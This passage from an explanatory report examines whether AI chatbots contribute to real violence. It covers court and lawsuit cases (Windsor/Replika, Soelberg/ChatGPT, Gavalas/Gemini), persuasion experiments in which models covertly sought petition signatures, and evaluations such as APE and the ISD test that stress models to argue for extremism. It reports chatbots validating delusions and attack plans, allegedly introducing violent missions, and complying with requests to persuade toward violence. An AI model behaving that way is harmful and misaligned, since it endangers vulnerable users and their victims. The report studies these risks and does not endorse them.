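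The choice of victims suggests that the later attackers didn't get all of their hatred from Christchurch. Of the four attackers in 2019 and the one in Buffalo, only the one in Norway set out to attack Muslims, as the Christchurch gunman had. Two targeted Jews, one targeted Mexicans and one targeted Black people. Amarasingam and colleagues call the Great Replacement an empty vessel that each attacker fills with his own prejudice. The attackers may have taken a common justification from the theory and a common method from the video, even though their hostilities differed.

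Imitation is also extremely rare among viewers. In the first 24 hours after Christchurch, Facebook blocked 1.2 million of the 1.5 million attempts to upload the video. If each of the remaining 300,000 copies had reached one person, the five later attackers would be one in every 60,000 viewers. The real audience was surely larger. Amarasingam and colleagues also mention dozens of smaller acts and attempts, but the rate would still be tiny if these were included. As with the 5G rumour, a low rate is weak evidence about whether the video caused any attacks. If it caused even one of the five, stopping its spread might have saved lives, and the other viewers would have lost almost nothing.

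James and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed making it a crime for killers to create such videos and penalizing people who share them. The Buffalo broadcast shows how difficult enforcement would be. Only 22 people watched it live before Twitch cut it off, but one of them saved a copy, which people viewed more than three million times on another site before it was removed.

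## Attacks and killings that followed conversations with chatbots

Since 2021, police, courts and bereaved families have linked several attacks and killings to conversations with chatbots. The Buffalo attacker wrote in his diary for six months without getting a reply, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds and responds to what the user has just written. The chatbot companies hold most of the records of these conversations, and the public has seen only extracts. With full records, these should in principle be the easiest cases to investigate, because the records show what the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order.

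A chatbot can play several roles in an act of violence:

- Introducing: a reply is the first to suggest violence, or to suggest a false belief that makes violence seem necessary.
- Validation: the replies agree with or encourage what the user already believes or plans.
- Assistance: the replies give practical help with carrying out the act.
- Recording: the user mentions a plan, and the replies make no difference to it.

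A chatbot that only records a plan doesn't cause the violence, but it leaves the company with a warning that might have prevented it.

### The Windsor Castle intrusion

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer saw 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped the crossbow when the officer ordered him to, and nobody was hurt. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. After hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, the sentencing judge set out in detail how the plan had developed (*R v Chail*, Hilliard, 2023).

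Chail had been using Replika, an app that lets people create an artificial companion. He called his companion Sarai. The dates show how late it arrived:

| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar |
| February to April | He applies to several armed services and a police force, in some cases to get closer to the royal family |
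| September | He searches online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 25 December | He enters the castle grounds |

The date of the original idea comes from Chail's own accounts, which varied. In his journal he traced the plan back to his schooldays, but he told one psychiatrist that he had planned for only two or three months. He had also written that he would "remove the parts of me lying" from the journal, so he may have made up some entries later. But even if he began planning only two months before Christmas, that was more than a month before he joined Replika, and the evidence of the online search and the purchase doesn't depend on his memory. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of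 the killing earlier in 2021, so Sarai did not introduce the idea.

The chatbot, Sarai, validated Chail's plan. Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person. The BBC reported that Sarai called his stated purpose "very wise". When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so, and when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told a psychiatrist that being with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big part of his motivation, so the chatbot may have given him an extra reason to go through with the plan.

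Sarai also gave Chail a reason to stop. On 11 December, after he wrote that he would probably die, the chatbot replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realized he was not a killer and walked out to surrender. Hilliard accepted this account. It is slightly at odds with the fact that an officer was already approaching Chail, and that Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. But he never fired, and he had nothing obvious to gain by crediting a chatbot with his change of mind.

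Without Replika, Chail would probably still have gone to Windsor or somewhere like it, because he already had a target, a motive and a weapon. It is less clear whether he would have kept his nerve until Christmas, or surrendered once he was inside. The chatbot may have either increased or reduced the danger to the Queen.

### What psychiatrists say about reinforced delusions

Since childhood, Chail had experienced imaginary figures, three men and a woman, who may have begun as comforters after sexual abuse. He came to believe that the woman and Sarai were the same being. After his arrest, he said the app might be an angel.

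The three psychiatrists who gave evidence to Hilliard disagreed about how ill Chail was. Brown and Hafferty, who had each overseen his care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic, meaning that he had lost contact with reality. Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, thought he was lonely, angry and depressed but knew that the figures were imaginary. The judge concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas and had become so no earlier than September. He found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness, which then "attached itself to his pre-existing preoccupations". He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital.

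Brown and Blackwood disagreed about Chail's diagnosis but had similar views of the chatbot's role. Brown thought that Chail's loneliness and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and Blackwood thought that its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Neither claimed that the conversations had made him ill.

People with psychosis often build delusions around whatever technology is at hand. Chail also heard voices in the static of his car radio. The chatbot Sarai played a different role from the radio because it could answer him. When he asked whether he was mad, it told him he was fine, whereas a friend might have expressed alarm.

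Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. When Chail asked on 18 December whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, it replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard saw merit in Hafferty's view that Chail tested reality by asking such questions but did not accept the answers.

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, because the exchange feels like one with a real person even though the user knows it is not. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed reported cases in *Delusions by design?* (2025) and concluded that chatbots may mirror, validate or amplify delusions, particularly in vulnerable users. They could not tell whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone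 without that vulnerability.

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and explained that the model had become too eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. This shows that a chatbot can reinforce users' states of mind on a large scale, but not how often that leads to a delusion, still less an attack. Reports of individual patients can't show how often either, because they don't compare the patients with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. Heavy use may also be partly a symptom, since a person at the start of a psychotic episode may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night.

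### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, dead in the house they shared. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Soelberg had posted hours of videos showing his conversations with ChatGPT.

He believed that people, including his mother, were conspiring against him. In the videos, ChatGPT assured him that he was not crazy. When his mother got angry at him for switching off a printer, it treated her reaction as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance device. When he claimed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, it replied that it believed him.

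Those replies are on record, though Soelberg chose which ones to publish. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's delusions and directed them at his mother. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, without admitting that ChatGPT had any part in causing the deaths. The estate also alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full conversations. According to the Associated Press, the published conversations do not discuss Soelberg killing his mother or himself.

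On this evidence, ChatGPT validated a belief about Adams but not a plan to kill her. It could still have been a cause of her death, because a man who is certain that his mother is poisoning him may need no further encouragement to kill her. But Soelberg's problems with drinking, suicide attempts and repeated contact with the police had begun years earlier. People with severe delusions also killed relatives they lived with long before chatbots existed.

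Chail's purchase in November showed that he had his plan before he started talking to the chatbot. No comparable evidence is public for Soelberg. The most useful evidence would be the first message that describes his mother as an enemy. If Soelberg wrote it, ChatGPT strengthened a suspicion he already had, but the estate's case is much stronger if ChatGPT suggested the idea first.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

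Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google the following March, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had sent Jonathan to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and leave no witnesses alive (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

The complaint describes a delusion that Gemini created almost from nothing. The passage quoted in the Miami Herald alleges that Gemini persuaded Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence in love with him, and that he had to lead a war to free it. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the chatbot allegedly began calling itself his wife in August and directed him on armed "missions" near the airport between 29 September and 1 October. The complaint states that he gave up when a truck he was expecting never arrived. No bystander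 was hurt.

Google disputes that Gemini worked this way. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that a spokesperson said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI, had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and is designed not to encourage real-world violence. Google's account and the father's could both be accurate. A chatbot can offer a hotline number in one reply and return to the story in the next, and Chail kept believing in Sarai after an equally plain disclaimer. The father also alleges, according to AI Law Wiki, that Gavalas's account triggered 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody intervened.

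So Google has in effect confirmed that the conversations took place and that some touched on a crisis, but it has not accepted the father's account of what caused the missions or the death. No court has tested that account. In May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a claim.

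If they are true, Gemini introduced the violence as well as validating it, which would make this case very different from Windsor. Gavalas might have become ill without Gemini, but it is hard to see what else would have sent him to that place on that day to wait for a truck. The share attributable to Gemini would be close to 100 percent, though the attack did not happen.

In a long conversation, it can be hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea. A user asks for a story about a secret war, the chatbot continues it, the user adds a detail, and after 200 messages neither has clearly proposed anything. The father alleges that Gemini adopted its persona without being asked. The complaint quotes only selected messages, so confirming or refuting this would require the full conversations.

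### Tumbler Ridge and other cases of planning

In February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren, in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia, Canada. Authorities say she used ChatGPT to plot the attack for months, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The reported issues are her use of ChatGPT for planning and OpenAI's response to the warning signs. Nobody quoted in the report claims that ChatGPT gave her the idea or talked her into it.

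OpenAI had closed her account months earlier for breaking its rules. An employee reviewed the conversations but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account. It told Canadian lawmakers that it was improving its detection of people who evade bans, and that under its new protocols it would have referred the banned account to the police.

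The word "imminent" was probably part of the problem, because someone can plan an attack for months before being about to carry it out. Chail planned for most of a year and the Buffalo attacker for at least six months, so such a threshold would have excluded both until the last days. A lower threshold would catch more people like them, but also many more who will never attack anyone. Closing the account doesn't seem to have helped much, since the attacker could carry on elsewhere and OpenAI could no longer monitor her.

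A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Police referred the Buffalo attacker to a hospital, and he still carried out his attack. Canadian police would have had to find enough in the conversations to justify measures that lasted for months.

The published accounts of the company's review don't describe ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether it assisted her or only recorded her plans. "Using ChatGPT" could mean getting tactical advice that she would not have found elsewhere, or typing violent fantasies and getting refusals.

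Two lawsuits allege assistance more directly. In the first, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Florida's attorney general, who also accuses OpenAI of facilitating that shooting, wants a law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports. The second lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

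Helping a user plan an attack raises a different causal question from validating his beliefs, because the information may be available elsewhere. After a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said that he had used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI responded that the answers had contained only information already public on the internet. If that is right, he could have used a search engine, and the chatbot saved him some time. This defence is weaker when the user is disorganized or easily discouraged, since he might give up if he had to search for the information himself. It also doesn't apply to validation, because a search engine doesn't tell a user that it believes him.

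### Would the violence have happened anyway?

Sorting the cases by role gives a rough answer for each, though most entries rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | What the chatbot did | Evidence | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | Validated the plan, and at one point discouraged it | Chat extracts and a judge's findings | Chail would probably still have tried |
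| Soelberg, 2025 | Validated a delusion about the victim | Conversations he published, and a lawsuit | Unclear |
| Gavalas, 2025 | Introduced and validated violence (alleged) | A complaint that Google disputes | Probably no trip to the airport, if the complaint is accurate |
| Florida State University, 2025 | Assisted (alleged) | Lawsuits | Unclear, depends on the help he received |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Assisted or merely recorded | Statements by authorities and OpenAI | Unclear, though nothing reported suggests that ChatGPT supplied the motive |
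| North Carolina | Validated a delusion and assisted (alleged) | A lawsuit | Unclear |

The Gavalas case has the strongest alleged effect but some of the weakest evidence. Chail's case is the best documented, and it shows that he had a plan months before he began talking to the chatbot. This difference may be a coincidence, but lawyers draft complaints to make the defendant's product look like the main cause. Gavalas's alleged path could look different once a court sees all the messages, just as Chail's would have looked different to anyone who had read his chats but not the receipt for his crossbow.

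### A few cases among a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and six cases among a billion is one for every 167 million users. The true number of cases is certainly higher, as the Las Vegas explosion shows. Neither the list of cases nor the low rate establishes whether chatbots cause killings.

The United Nations put the worldwide homicide rate in 2021 at 5.8 victims per 100,000 people. Suppose that AI users are much less violent than average and commit one killing per 100,000 users each year. A billion users would then commit 10,000 killings a year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of the killers would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before, some of them about the person they killed. Investigators who search the phones of enough murderers will find disturbing conversations, just as they would find the video in Town A.

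In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, but in a group that large a few would have done so even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, and their conversations would have looked much like Soelberg's.

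The low rate is weak evidence about cause, as it was for the 5G rumour. If chatbots increased killings by their users by 1 percent, the yearly total would rise from 10,000 to 10,100. Nobody could detect that increase in national crime figures, and the additional killings would involve fewer than one user in ten million. Few of those cases would become public, because relatives may not have the dead person's password and the companies rarely publish conversations.

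Any such list also omits any attacks that chatbots talked people out of, because those leave no victim, lawsuit or news story. Chail's case came to light because he had already climbed into the castle grounds before he remembered Sarai's advice. Nobody knows how many people have received similar advice earlier and stayed at home, so chatbots could increase violence overall, reduce it or have almost no effect.

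Researchers could compare outcomes before and after a company changes how agreeable its chatbot is for everybody on the same day, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. Comparing users with non-users would tell them less, since the two groups differ in many other ways. Killings are too rare to show the effect, but emergency psychiatric admissions might be common enough if hospitals recorded which chatbot a patient had been using and the company shared the dates of its changes.

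### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The companies' main legal defence is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and it does not depend on causation. They have invoked it instead of Section 230, which protected the platforms in the Buffalo case but fits chatbots less well because the replies come from the company's own system and not from other users.

The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, sued Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Character.AI used this defence, arguing that the First Amendment barred all such claims because they challenge expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Users also have a right to receive information. The article cites the worry that, without this protection, a government could dictate what chatbots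 may tell people about gender or marriage. That concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the companies, because a rule that lets courts punish a chatbot's reply as a defect could also let legislatures ban replies they consider wrong.

In the Gavalas case, Google makes a related argument that although the complaint attacks Gemini's design, the claims are really about its output, and that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability to ideas and their effect on listeners (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). The plaintiffs argued in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", and that mimicking human language does not give a dangerous product constitutional protection (MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026)). The widow in the Florida State University case has also told a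 federal court that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense.

In the best-known ruling so far, Judge Anne Conway let the Setzer lawsuit against Character.AI and Google proceed in May 2025. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech (Claims Journal, 2025). She rejected their free-speech defence "at least for now", according to AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025), but allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' right to receive the output. The free-speech group FIRE, on its page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes her analysis as cursory and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

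Plaintiffs have a practical reason to focus on design, because a design claim requires only that the company should have foreseen the danger, not that it intended harm. American law allows punishment for incitement only when a speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and nobody alleges that Google's staff wanted an attack in Miami.

None of this will settle what caused the violence. A court could rule that a reply was protected speech even if it led directly to a killing, or let a family's claim proceed without hearing evidence about what the killer would have done without the chatbot.

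### The prosecutors' letter

On 3 December 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and called the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings a "growing threat". Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letter, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They argue that chatbots validate harmful impulses by mirroring what users write, and that chatbots also give tactical advice. Two of their three examples are suicides, including Setzer's. The third is Tumbler Ridge, where the reported problem was planning, so the letter offers no example of a chatbot persuading someone to shoot another person.

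The proposed safeguards address different roles a chatbot can play. Blocking information about illegal or untraceable guns would reduce the assistance it gives. Having people review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams would allow a response to plans that a chatbot has merely recorded. The prosecutors point out that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

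They want a "crisis protocol" to counter validation. It would start when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and the user couldn't turn it off by calling the conversation role play. If it also covered crossbows, it might have ended Chail's conversations on 5 December, when he first called himself an assassin, before Sarai could reassure him about his timing or agree to meet him after death. He would also have missed the reply of 11 December, though a crisis message could have told him the same thing.

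## Experiments on whether AI can move people to act

Chat logs can't show what Jaswant Singh Chail or Stein-Erik Soelberg would have done without a chatbot. Experiments can test whether a chatbot changes what people do, because researchers randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive AI or to talk with an AI about something else. But the acts they measure have to be harmless, so researchers have used signing petitions and making small donations.

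### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant got one of eight real petitions at random, on causes such as preventing nuclear war, protecting trees or ending the suffering of mother pigs. About four in five then talked to a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The others, the control group, chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

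To sign, participants had to open the petition's website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive the campaign's emails and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group, or about one additional signature for every eight conversations. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher, or about one for every five. These effects are similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers. The second experiment used newer models, different prompts and two new petitions, so it is unclear why its effect was larger.

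Persuasion seems to have had less effect on acts that took more effort. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave 8p more than the control group. Participants could also raise 3p for the organization with each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The two measures use different units, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that persuasion has less effect as the effort rises.

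Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. Outside a survey, few people would spend seven minutes with a chatbot meant to get their signature.

### Why information changed attitudes but not action

Participants also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the approaches that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 approaches (five AI models, each with three types of prompt) and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The table gives the correlations across approaches, with approximate 95 percent confidence intervals based on the number of approaches.

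| Correlation between | First experiment (15 approaches) | Second experiment (8 strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| How much participants said they learned and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| How much participants said they learned and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

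The first row rules out very little. The true correlation could be above 0.5 in the first experiment and nearly 0.8 in the second, which would make attitudes a useful guide to action. It could also be clearly negative. Chance adds noise to every estimate too, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, chance alone would produce roughly a third of the observed variation in signing between strategies. (The test statistic for differences between them was 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7.)

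The correlation also compares approaches, not people. It doesn't show whether the participants who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

There is stronger evidence that supplying facts can change attitudes more than other approaches do without getting more people to act. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported earlier experiments that measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. It found that prompting an AI to supply facts about an issue was the most persuasive approach. In the first petition experiment, the same kind of prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about 12 percentage points with that prompt and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

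Participants' reports of how much they learned fit this. In the first experiment, the intervals in the second and third rows of the table don't overlap, so reported learning was more closely linked to attitude change than to signing. That analysis was exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered it for the second experiment, but eight strategies were too few to separate the two correlations clearly.

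Every strategy, including presenting facts, raised signing by at least 16.2 points. But facts had no advantage over alternatives such as emotional appeals or getting participants to plan when, where and how they would act. Planning raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

A likely explanation is that facts mostly affect people who aren't yet convinced, and those people are unlikely to sign. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale of support still opposes the petition, while someone who starts at 6 needs a push to sign now rather than new facts.

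Hackenburg and colleagues found this pattern in another exploratory analysis, which split participants by their earlier views. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings had no room to rise, and concluded that this didn't explain the difference.

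Some of the evidence on real violence looks similar. VKontakte increased hate crime in Russian cities where nationalism was already strong, and RTLM seems to have coordinated Rwandans who already favoured killing. If AI works the same way, the main danger is its effect on people who already think violence is justified.

### AI against professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from June 2026, compared AI with 18 professional canvassers whose company had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. In the experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

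The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p over the control group's, and the AI by about 21p. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Information about an act can evidently help move people to do it, though the experiment didn't compare this strategy with others.

The typed format also gave the AI an advantage. In the same project's experiments on attitudes, AI models wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. They did not repeat this test with donations.

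In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. In the experiments on attitudes, the effect shrank from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale but was still 1.9 points after five to ten months.

### From a petition to an attack

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also tracks behaviour in public policy, finance and health. All of these acts are very different from assault. Signing takes a minute and an email address, and participants donated from money they had only just received. Signing is also legal and safe, whereas Edgar Welch risked being shot and got four years in prison.

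Moral inhibition may be the biggest difference between signing a petition and attacking someone. Someone who agrees with a petition rarely sees anything wrong with signing it, so the AI only has to overcome inertia. But most people who share a violent man's grievance would still think it wrong to stab a stranger. Several strategies in the petition experiments appeal to values that participants already hold, and for most people those values are a reason not to attack anyone.

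Timing differs too. Participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, whereas the Buffalo attacker kept returning to his plan through six months of doubts. Persuasion that fades quickly seems more dangerous in a crowd, like the one in Hanley that set off for a mosque soon after hearing a false claim. But a chatbot can repeat its encouragement every day. Chail talked to Sarai for more than three weeks, while these experiments tested single conversations.

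We therefore can't estimate an effect on violence from the 19.7-point effect on signing, and no ethical experiment could measure one. Even an experiment that persuaded people to commit a milder crime would be unethical, and it still wouldn't measure violence.

An ethics board might approve an experiment in which an AI tries to talk people out of violence, but the sample would have to be very large. If these conversations cut the number of attackers from two in a million to one in a million, researchers would need about 24 million people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The total is roughly the number of people in the UK aged 16 or over who are online.

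### Will a model argue for violence if told to?

Another option is to test what AI models will write, without a human audience. The research organization FAR.AI does this with its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives ethics as one reason for this design. It mentions an undisclosed persuasion experiment on a Reddit forum that raised severe ethical concerns, even though the experiment avoided topics such as incitement to crime.

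The test has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement, for example that the user should join the Islamic State group.
2. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing.
3. The two models exchange messages for three rounds.
4. A third model classifies each message from the model under test as an attempt to persuade or not. Separate software picks out refusals.

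APE has 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as physical violence, torture and mass murder. To check the classifier, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The classifier's label matched the majority's 84 percent of the time.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 83 percent of the statements about physical violence but refused every request to help with the same kinds of harmful acts, so its safeguards covered assistance much better than persuasion. Across all the clearly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in around 30 percent of cases, and OpenAI's o3 nearly always refused. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and this copy almost never refused.

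In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) say that they reported their worst Gemini results to Google, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme acts at least 50 percentage points less often.

That improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro tried on nearly all of them. Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75 percent of the time when the researchers removed two sentences from the standard prompt, which tell the model that it is taking part in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Its rate was only about 25 percent when they set it to reason for longer. The rates for successive Gemini Pro versions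 had gone up and down all year, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next.

APE measures whether a model will argue for something when told to. The classifier couldn't reliably grade how forceful an attempt was, so a feeble case for violence counts the same as a clever one. A high score means that someone who wants propaganda for violence could get the model to write it, but it doesn't show that a reader would believe the propaganda, let alone act on it. APE also differs from the Chail case, where nothing in the evidence suggests that anyone had told his chatbot to encourage an assassin.

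### What chatbots say to users with extremist views

A study published in July 2026 tested what happens when a user raises extremist ideas and nobody has told the chatbot to agree. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, carried it out for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. They tested 10 systems:

- six general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
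- three companion apps: Replika, Nomi and Character.ai
- Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a fringe social network popular with the far right.

Two analysts played users who were curious about extremist ideas, already convinced of them, or thinking about acting on them. The conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Each conversation had up to ten prompts, and the test produced about 1,800 responses. The analysts scored each response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

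One in 30 responses from the nine mainstream systems (54 in total) scored 4 or 5. That rate applies to conversations about extremism, not to everyday use. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 scored 4 or 5.

The companion apps produced 33 of the 54, although they made up only a third of the mainstream systems. This may be partly because the researchers had given the companions' characters traits such as "edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth".

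In the mainstream systems, the average score rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi had the largest increase, 1.5 points, and in some conversations it adopted views it had rejected at the start. Claude's score didn't rise.

Some of the increase may have come from the analysts, because only the first two prompts in each conversation were fixed. After that, the analysts could write their own prompts to press a system wherever they noticed a weakness, so the later turns were probably harder tests. The responses were no safer when the user was thinking about acting, with an average score of 1.7, compared with 1.8 when the user was only curious.

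No system encouraged violence, and even Arya argued for legal methods. The most common problem was support for a conspiracy theory, which appeared in 121 of the 216 high-risk responses. Arya produced 104 of those 121. The other 17 came from the mainstream systems, whose high-risk responses encouraged legal political action about as often. Nine mainstream responses were vague or uncritical about violence, all to users who were thinking about acting.

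Reinforcing a user's story was therefore much more common than inciting violence. The conversations that Soelberg published followed the same pattern.

The ISD test had no real users either, only analysts playing a part, so it can't show whether any of these responses would have changed someone's beliefs or behaviour. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how such conversations relate to real-world action.

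### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI can also weaken the kind of belief that has led to violence. In experiments published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it by addressing the reasons they gave. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. These effects are large, perhaps partly because participants rated the exact belief the chatbot had just argued against.

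Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why this works in *Just the Facts*. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, when they halved the length of the replies, and even when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments reduced the effect substantially.

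This fits the petition experiments, where facts also drove changes in attitude. But facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, so a large drop in belief may not mean a large change in behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites another 2026 study in which language models did the opposite and persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when few facts were available, in the days after two shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all suspected a conspiracy. A conversation with the AI reduced their belief by about 7 points more, on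 a 100-point scale, than a conversation about an unrelated topic. It also worked better than a list of the known facts.

After the Kirk shooting, Costello and colleagues also asked about support for political violence. The average score was about 12 both for people who had discussed the conspiracy with the AI and for those who had talked about something unrelated. Support was already so low that it had little room to fall, so the result is weak evidence about people who favour violence.

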